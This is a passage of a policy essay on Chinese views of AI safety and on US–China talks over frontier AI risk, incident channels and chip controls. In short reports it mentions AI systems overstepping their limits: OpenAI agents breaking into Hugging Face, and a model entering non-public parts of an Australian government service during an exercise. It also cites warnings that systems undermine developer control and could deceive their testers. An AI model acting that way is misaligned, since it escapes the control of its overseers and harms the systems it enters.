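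Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly to have a part in global governance, and less out of fear of catastrophe. Still, the existence of British and American safety institutes helped the founders argue for a Chinese one. That would have been a bad argument if officials had thought of AI safety as a Western trap.

The founders accepted a narrow role for CnAISDA in exchange for official support. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself, and it imposed no requirements on Chinese developers.

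### What laboratories and companies have promised

Some of CnAISDA's members do test models. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has written a framework for frontier risks that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no system should cross. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that the framework builds on the laboratory's own "AI-45° Law". Leading American companies also use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so the laboratory is using a method familiar in the West under a Chinese slogan.

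Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the original Seoul commitments, but 17 signed the AI Industry Alliance of China's domestic pledge in December 2024. The companies may have trusted a Chinese forum more than a foreign one, or perhaps few of them were invited to Seoul.

Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Lee says companies do not do more because they worry most about their models producing politically sensitive content, since a violation could ruin the business. Catastrophic risk seems distant by comparison, regardless of what they think of Anthropic.

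### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on AI on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's. It was probably not a reply. The Hong Kong news service etnet, in *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026), reports that the essay also appeared in that year's eighth issue of the magazine 《中国网信》, so Chen had very likely finished it before Amodei published. Lee calls the magazine *Cybersecurity Magazine*, but *wangxin* (网信) is short for "cybersecurity and informatization", so the English name omits digital development.

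The financial site JRJ, in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), reproduces Chen's account of the risks, which he lists in this order:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up antagonism. Chen notes that China has more than 500 million users of AI products.
2. **Cyberattacks.** Models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much cheaper and easier to find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure.
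3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spies use AI to collect data, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. **Monopoly.** Countries with a lead in AI restrict other countries' access to advanced technology.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, nobody knows who is responsible for automated decisions, and the law lags behind.
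6. **War.** The side whose algorithms perceive, judge and strike more precisely will take the initiative on the battlefield.

Chen puts the threat to Party rule first. According to Lee, Chen warned that a convincing fake about a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. His six risks don't include an AI system escaping human control, although the framework released the next day gives that danger a prominent place. His list fits his ministry's job of catching spies and protecting the political system.

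Chen's complaint about America appears under the fourth risk, though Zaobao points out that he does not name the country. He says that "relevant countries" act in the name of "safeguarding national security" when they blacklist companies, control technology, monopolize industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems. The foreign ministry said something similar about chips in October 2022. In this passage, Chen does not accuse anyone of inventing or exaggerating the dangers of AI, or of using AI safety as the excuse, so he does not express even the weak version of the containment view. His objection to closed models does apply to companies like Anthropic, which may keep its model weights private partly for safety reasons.

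Chen wants stronger Party leadership, a platform for monitoring AI, regular guidance for companies, and more research on Chinese chips and software. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports both Chen's warnings and Beijing's refusal to slow down. The two are consistent, because a slower pace in Chinese laboratories would do little about most of the risks Chen describes. It would not stop foreign deepfakes, American hacking tools or espionage, and it could worsen China's position in war and its dependence on foreign technology. Only the fifth risk would clearly become easier to manage, because lawmakers would have more time to catch up.

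### Falling behind as a security risk

Chen's list depends on the common argument in Chinese policy that technological weakness is itself a danger. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI and called for self-reliance as well as safe and orderly development, according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Zhu, in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, quotes him as saying there that China must "face the gaps squarely" and redouble its efforts. Zhu treats technology as a key support for the whole national security system.

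The argument is roughly that American models can find weaknesses in Chinese networks faster than people can repair them, so defenders need models of similar ability. China cannot rely on American models, because their owners can withhold them, or on American chips. It therefore has to develop its own quickly, and any delay leaves its networks and army exposed for longer.

This argument has some merit. CNA reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The American company learned that a defender may need a capable model it can run under its own control.

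But the argument supports faster work on cyber defence and chips better than faster work on everything. A model that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou could damage Chinese networks first. The argument also concerns the gap with America, which an equal slowdown would not change. A Chinese official who accepts the argument has strong reasons to refuse a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls, but much weaker reasons to refuse an equal slowdown that both countries could verify.

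Amodei reasons the same way about democracies, which he thinks would be in grave danger if China took the lead. Neither his argument nor Chen's depends on suspicion of the other side's safety advocates. But suspicion makes the argument more persuasive in Beijing, because a gap seems more dangerous if the country ahead is deliberately widening it.

### Control and speed

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans are debating safety and speed, or how fast models should improve given how well people can test and secure them. In China, she writes, the main tension is between control and speed. The Party worries that the spread of AI will weaken its command of information, data and social order, but it also wants AI in use everywhere as soon as possible. The government's "AI+" plan aims for new intelligent devices and AI agents to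 pass 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

Lee associates control mostly with the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator, and speed mostly with the planning agency and the industry ministry. People who work on frontier risk, including those at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have much less power than either group. She also finds little sign in the army's public doctrine that officers want restraint.

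If she is right, the American calls for a slowdown had no natural supporters among the powerful ministries. Security officials want to supervise AI, which does not require slowing its progress, and economic officials want people to use it sooner. Both groups could have turned Amodei down without considering his motives.

The analysis fits Chen's essay very well but the framework less well, because the regulator that Lee places on the side of control also supervised its passages on recursive self-improvement. Lee acknowledges that the camps overlap. Sheehan and Singer suggest that they might overlap here because an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. A government preoccupied with control therefore has its own reason to fear runaway AI, independent of American arguments.

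*AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of human-level AI but makes it a medium-to-low priority. The think tank chose that ranking because it thinks loss of control is unlikely to happen soon, which is a judgement about technology rather than American motives.

### Does suspicion shape policy or only its language?

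Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese policy follows the country's confidence in its technology and economy. If they are right, officials cite distrust of America only to justify choices they would have made anyway. Another explanation is that this distrust drives policy, leading officials to neglect or reject whatever Western advocates recommend.

The record since 2018 supports Singer and Sheehan. The trade war began that year, so officials had reason to resent Washington throughout, but the strictness of Chinese regulation went up and down. From 2020 to 2022 China's leaders believed the country had largely caught up in AI, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. In that period regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote demanding rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The softer rules of 2023 came only after ChatGPT's release and the economic slump.

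Their account explains how strict the government is better than it explains which risks officials worry about. It also fits less well with the period since DeepSeek's success, which raised confidence but not growth. The growing attention to loss of control seems to be a response to the technology itself, since by 2026 TC260 could cite reported incidents.

The timing is also evidence against the idea that suspicion drives policy. Concern about human control of AI had entered Chinese policy by September 2021, a year before the big chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment cautions that when leaders spoke earlier of "controllable" AI, they seemed to mean national security and sovereign control over the technology. The 2025 framework came out in the same month as Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers, and the 2026 edition came out the day after the Global Times attacked Amodei. Drafting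 takes months, so neither edition was a response to those events. But nobody withdrew or postponed the 2026 edition to avoid seeming to agree with Amodei.

Later official statements are better evidence. On 15 September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who had complained of "fear-mongering" the day before, called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may read the article as the journal's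 own view. But its editors evidently did not think Amodei had made the subject off limits.

American chip controls may also have weakened Chinese regulation, independently of any distrust of safety advocates, because they contributed to the fear of falling behind that softened the 2023 rules. If Singer and Sheehan are right, Western advocates who support tighter controls should expect some of the same effect again. The controls may slow Chinese laboratories, but they also give Beijing a reason to regulate those laboratories less.

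Suspicion could still have stopped Chinese officials from making some proposals. CNA notes that China has not suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic wants. This is weak evidence, because a one-party state might dislike independent monitors anyway. Some official may also privately favour a slowdown and have kept quiet since September for fear of sounding like Amodei, but there is no public evidence of this.

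### How Chinese advocates make their case

Chinese writers who want more attention to AI risk tend to frame it in the Party's own language. A commentary on the Global Times' Chinese website, Zhang Xin's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, begins with Xi's remark that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. Zhang praises China's advantages in AI before listing the dangers, which range from biased algorithms and job losses to loss of control. He then accuses "certain Western countries" of trying to use AI to contain others, which he says adds to the world's safety risks. This accusation does not replace his warning about AI, and it may even protect him from being seen as pro-American.

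Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar, makes a different case in an article for an American magazine, which her university published in Chinese as *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). She accepts that dialogue cannot end the competition between China and the United States, but argues that it can still help them manage shared risks and avoid a crisis. As evidence that both sides are coming to care about safety, she cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and two Chinese company heads, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu. Because she cites Chinese executives too, a Chinese reader can accept her point without deferring to an American.

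Neither writer explains these choices, so it is only an inference that they want to avoid sounding Western. Ordinary political caution would lead them to write in much the same way. Chinese policy writers normally quote Xi and put development next to security, whatever the subject.

The official vocabulary has drawbacks. A ministry can claim to have made AI "controllable" by tightening censorship, which does nothing about a model that deceives its testers. An advocate who always says that safety and development go together will also find it awkward to argue that a particular model should be delayed. Chinese officials can still delay models when they want to. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules for generative AI.

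## How has the suspicion affected international agreements on frontier AI risk?

At international meetings on AI, Chinese officials often complain about American restrictions, but they keep attending. Since 2023 they have signed a declaration in Britain on catastrophic risk, backed an American resolution at the United Nations and agreed to set up a channel with Washington for reporting AI incidents. None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may develop frontier AI. President Trump has ruled out such a limit for American reasons, so it is unknown whether Chinese suspicion would have prevented one.

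### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wanted the invitation withdrawn. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, a principle in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced two weeks earlier.

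On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading AI companies on testing new models before release. British ministers had said beforehand that they might reserve some sessions for like-minded countries. China signed the general warning but had no part in the testing agreement, so a Chinese official who complains about "exclusive groups" can fairly cite this example.

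American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI risk, which Biden and Xi had arranged the previous November. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and repression" in AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology.

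The Chinese delegation complained about trade restrictions, as it had since 2022, and in these accounts it did not accuse the Americans of using AI safety as a pretext. But trade restrictions and AI safety were already hard to separate. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation, later represented Anthropic before the Senate, where he argued for chip controls. A Chinese official could understandably wonder whether the Americans had raised AI risk in Geneva to hold China back, though Chhabra's career doesn't show that anyone did.

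The two governments did not hold formal talks on AI risk again for two years. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the newsletter *AI Safety in China* credits the Geneva talks for that agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the lack of progress in Geneva on who was in the delegations, and want future ones to pair senior officials with technical experts. The change of American president in January 2025 probably also contributed to the two-year gap.

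At the United Nations, China and the United States supported each other's AI resolutions in 2024. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July, the United States co-sponsored China's resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computers they need to use AI. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. China's resolution calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, an indirect complaint about export controls, but it is non-binding, so the United States could support it without changing any of its rules. The resolution contains little about catastrophic risk.

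### China's own plan and organisation

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in the city. He complained of chip shortages and barriers to exchanging talent, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The plan also called for risk assessments and for countries to share information about threats.

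By the time Li spoke, the American and Chinese governments were each trying to keep the other from setting international rules for AI. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own AI Action Plan, in which it told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and to enforce chip controls more strictly.

The suspicion's clearest international effect has probably been to give China a reason to found its own group, if Chinese leaders expect American-led groups to exclude them or to set terms that favour American companies. They would also have other reasons, such as gaining prestige and finding customers for Chinese models. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

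In May 2025 China held official AI talks in Beijing with Britain, a close American ally, so it has not avoided Western governments in general. The head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department chaired the talks, and officials from the planning agency, the science ministry and the internet regulator attended (China's Foreign Ministry, 2025). Britain had put much less pressure on Chinese AI than the United States had, so the talks fit the idea that restrictions cause more of the distrust than safety arguments do.

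### The agreement to resume talks in May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May and said the two leading AI powers needed to work together on development as well as governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not say what the talks would cover. *AI Safety in China* quotes US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors.

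Both governments have an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. But restricting open-weight models, the most direct way to do this, would mainly burden Chinese developers. A Chinese negotiator could therefore agree with Bessent's goal but suspect that such restrictions were meant to contain Chinese AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this problem by keeping open-source policy, export controls and access to American models off the agenda. They want officials to exchange technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, without negotiating a treaty. This would probably make the talks easier to hold, but it would also exclude every subject on which China accuses the United States of containment. The talks could therefore meet their goals without reducing the suspicion.

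Chinese commentators were suspicious of the invitation. Asia Times reported that in July state media and other commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage in AI, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls further. The following month, the state-linked account Yuyuantantian set out the conditions described earlier, including proof that American companies follow the same safety rules, but Beijing still sent a delegation.

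### The SI Dialogue and the incident channel

The first session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, a week after the Global Times attacked Amodei's essay. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent for trade talks, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end of a report about trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

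This arrangement puts trade negotiators in charge of a subject that includes loss of control over AI. In Geneva, by contrast, the Chinese delegation came from the foreign and science ministries, the internet regulator and other bodies. Senior officials use the trade channel often, which is an advantage. But either side could trade a concession on AI risk for one on soybeans or chips, and suspicious people in both capitals will look for signs of this.

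Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one:

| Subject | Chinese text | American text |
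|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI |
| Next exchange | "In November 2026" | "By November 2026" |
| Channel | Bilateral, for AI incidents | Bilateral, for SI incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and kept writing "AI". Trump evidently means all AI, since he told reporters he dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so someone reading the American text literally might think the channel excludes today's models.

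Neither passage mentions chips, distillation or the pace of development. They also omit nearly all the details a channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a government would have to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash.

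In an accident in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the same thing had happened to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the cause was a runaway program or an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the hotline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

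The incident would also test how much the two sides trusted each other, because even a deliberate attacker would say its model had acted by accident. A channel would be more useful if the warning came before the victim noticed the break-in and included technical records that the victim could check against its own.

After the September talks, Yuyuantantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* described what China wanted from the next round. A person close to the Chinese negotiators had told the account that the two sides left specific issues for November because time was short in September. The first was a shared scale of AI risks, including a definition of serious loss of control. The account also wanted rules on which incidents governments must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to those that don't. Finally, it asked for a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of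 AI.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects.

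The two lists overlap on incidents, and Yuyuantantian's demands there are stricter than anything Bessent said in public. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing sees incident reporting as an American trap. China's silence on testing might come from distrust, because detailed testing methods can reveal what a model can do, but the ministry might equally have left testing out to keep its summary short. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even this.

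### The Shenzhen meeting and the November chip rule

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use chips they could not import. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he was offering China cooperation on AI risk while his department cut off some of China's computing power. He saw no contradiction, and said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against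 "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

That remark supports the weak version of the containment view, because Bessent cited a danger from AI as a reason to keep China behind. We can't infer much from it about safety advocates, whose call for a slowdown he had rejected in September.

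Global Times (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. It quotes trade scholar He Weiwen as saying that Washington needed to take concrete steps to remove the new friction. But Xi went ahead with the meeting and told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

Xi had other reasons to be friendly. The two governments were extending a trade truce and cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the presidents expected to meet again in December. Trade may therefore explain his restraint after the chip rule better than fear of runaway AI does.

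The most concrete result announced in Shenzhen was an understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might cover only the start of an attack.

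According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The Global Times' account of Xi's remarks mentions human control of AI but not the military. The 2024 Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. Until China confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat the new understanding as an American report of a conversation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council welcomed the understanding but told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

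### Did the November round take place?

Reports conflict on whether the date of the next AI dialogue has been confirmed. On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had formally confirmed it for the 27th, and that officials were preparing it under the trade mechanism. Three days later the Chinese news site Caixin published an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wanted the two sides to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The photo caption still gave the date only as November.

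In early December, the Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

These accounts could all be accurate, because a meeting on 27 November would have come eight days after the one in Shenzhen. But none of them describes such a meeting, and talks between officials this senior normally produce at least a short statement. The governments could also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the American text in September. So Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, but it is doubtful whether their officials did the detailed work that Yuyuantantian had described. Nobody has publicly blamed containment for the uncertainty.

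### Scientists, scholars and a senator

Unofficial contacts have gone further than official ones. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of senior Western and Chinese scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. The red lines that Andrew Yao and Zhang Peng signed in March 2024 came from the second meeting, in Beijing. In Venice that September, the participants asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that some systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their developers' control, and called for red lines that countries could verify.

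The Chinese signatories asked for more than either government has accepted. Their views are weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general, because a scientist who thought AI safety was a Western trick would probably not have accepted the invitation. But the Chinese government let two of the meetings take place in China, which it probably would not have done if it saw the whole subject as hostile.

Track II dialogues, in which scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments, are older than the official channel. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019, continuing through the chip controls and the two-year gap in official talks. Each side has also published three reports on the meaning of AI terms, and the lack of an agreed definition of "incident"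 is one of the things delaying the official channel.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun describes such meetings as a supplement that can build agreement among experts and eventually support official talks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, partly because the technology may have benefits there, and would rather look for red lines that both sides could accept.

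In October 2025 another Track II meeting, this one on the digital economy, produced a joint text, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published. Although the rivalry remained unresolved, the participants agreed that both countries see AI as central to their future competitiveness and that it carries systemic risks no country can handle alone.

Senator Bernie Sanders held an unusual panel on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026, inviting Chinese experts to discuss human extinction. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video. The panelists in the room with Sanders were David Krueger, an AI researcher, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter three years earlier.

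The reception in China seems to have been friendly, though the evidence is thin. Several Chinese sites carried sympathetic commentary. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, called the discussion sound and well informed. He proposed that the two governments set up a joint committee to write tests for AI systems that seek power or act against people. He thought humanity should put aside "geopolitical differences and apparent ulterior motives", so he was aware of the suspicion but did not consider it decisive.

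Sanders's warning had come with an appeal for cooperation, whereas Amodei's came with a request for tighter controls. The contrast suggests that the demands attached to a warning affect how it is received in China. But none of the senior experts at the Hong Kong forum in December, which Xue moderated, backed a slowdown, so the polite hearing Sanders received fell well short of agreement.

### Why can some measures survive distrust?

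A simple calculation helps to explain why two governments that distrust each other might agree on a hotline but not on a pause. Suppose that a government thinks the other side is sincere with probability *p*. If the other side is sincere, the measure brings a benefit *B*. If it is not, the measure brings a cost *C*, for example because the other side cheats and pulls ahead. The government should accept when

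*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Rearranging gives *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). The figures below are invented to show how the rule works:

| Measure | Benefit if the other side is sincere | Cost if it is not | Accept if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in frontier development | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Exchange of testing methods | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pause with inspections that expose cheating early | 10 | 2 | 0.17 |
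| Incident channel | 2 | 0.1 | about 0.05 |

A Chinese official who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the Americans were sincere would accept everything here except the pause without inspections. If a new chip rule from Washington lowered his estimate to 10 percent, he would refuse to exchange testing methods or agree to either kind of pause. He would still want the incident channel, because a false alarm would do him little harm and a true one could prevent a war.

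Someone who holds the middle version of the containment view has a low *p* because he doubts American motives. Someone who holds the strong version also has a low *B* because he doubts the danger. If he values a pause at 1 instead of 10, he needs to be 91 percent sure that the Americans are sincere. If he values the channel at only 0.1, he needs to be 50 percent sure to accept even that.

Inspections can substitute for trust because they limit the damage if a country misjudges the other side. In the table, they lower the *p* required for a pause from 0.50 to 0.17. Advocates who want Chinese agreement may therefore achieve more by improving verification than by insisting that their intentions are good.

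The benefit of an agreement to a government is the reduction in danger minus the harm from slowing its own AI. Suppose a president values the reduction in danger at 10 but puts the harm to his country from slower AI at 12, even if the other side kept every promise. His net benefit is −2, so he should refuse however much he trusts the other side. Trump seems to be in this position, and Gao Wen, who says that development comes first, may be too.

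### How well does this fit the record?

The main steps since 2023 look like this:

| Step | What governments agreed | What somebody refused or left out | Did anyone give containment as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A warning of catastrophic harm | The testing agreement did not include China | No |
| Geneva, May 2024 | To keep communicating | No joint text | China complained of restrictions, but not as a reason to refuse |
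| UN resolution, July 2024 | Help for poorer countries | Limits on frontier AI were not on the table | No |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Nothing between the two powers | Washington resolved to counter Chinese influence | China complained of an "exclusive game" |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold an AI dialogue | The scope stayed open | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Trump refused to slow down or share technology | No, he gave the American lead |
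| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An unwritten understanding on military decisions | Trump refused global regulation | No |

The measures that required little commitment survived, as the calculation predicts. Beijing accepted the incident channel less than two weeks after its newspapers had accused American companies of containment, and Xi still wanted to coordinate on AI risk three days after the chip rule.

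The other half of the prediction, that distrust defeats demanding measures, is harder to test. In the seven steps above, neither government offered the other a pause, a limit on computing power or laboratory inspections, so China had no such offer to refuse out of suspicion. Suspicion may still have kept these proposals off the agenda, if officials on both sides knew they would fail, but the public record can't show whether it did.

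The American refusals are much better documented. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. CBS News reports that he said afterwards he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because America was leading by a lot, and that he was "not looking to open it up". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He was defending American superiority and freedom from foreign rules, and these reasons did not depend on Chinese suspicion of containment.

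The United States is also reluctant to join international AI agreements in general, not just agreements with China. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that China signed at a summit in Paris. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Xi, meanwhile, has asked the United Nations to take the lead. China can praise global regulation at little risk while the United States blocks it, so its statements do not prove that it would accept strict limits.

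Trump's confidence in a large American lead may have helped produce the modest measures. Chan told The Straits Times that this confidence gave the president more room to approve talks, although Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. This is some evidence for Amodei's claim that a lead makes cooperation easier, at least when the leader doesn't have to give up anything.

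The calculation does not easily explain why governments sometimes break off even contacts that demand little of them. In August 2022 China cancelled talks with the American military on safety at sea to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Those talks had demanded almost nothing of Beijing, which made them convenient to cancel, since China could show anger without hurting itself much. The same talks went ahead in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, as Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports, only days after the chip rule.

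Beijing evidently did not think the chip rule deserved the punishment it had given Pelosi's visit. An AI incident channel would be just as easy to suspend in a crisis over Taiwan, when the two governments would need it most. China may also put the harm from an insincere partner higher than 0.1. Chinese strategists have long worried that hotlines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, because they expect to be able to talk their way out of trouble.

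The small commitment involved also does not explain why the channel was still so vague ten weeks after the presidents had approved it. Distrust is one possible reason, since each side may fear that a precise duty to report would expose its laboratories' failures. Alternatively, the trade negotiators may have been busy with other things. In Hong Kong, Gong Ke proposed that the governments first agree on what counts as an AI accident, which would help to separate these explanations. A definition would reveal no secrets, so if the two sides could not agree on one, bureaucratic delay would become a less convincing explanation.
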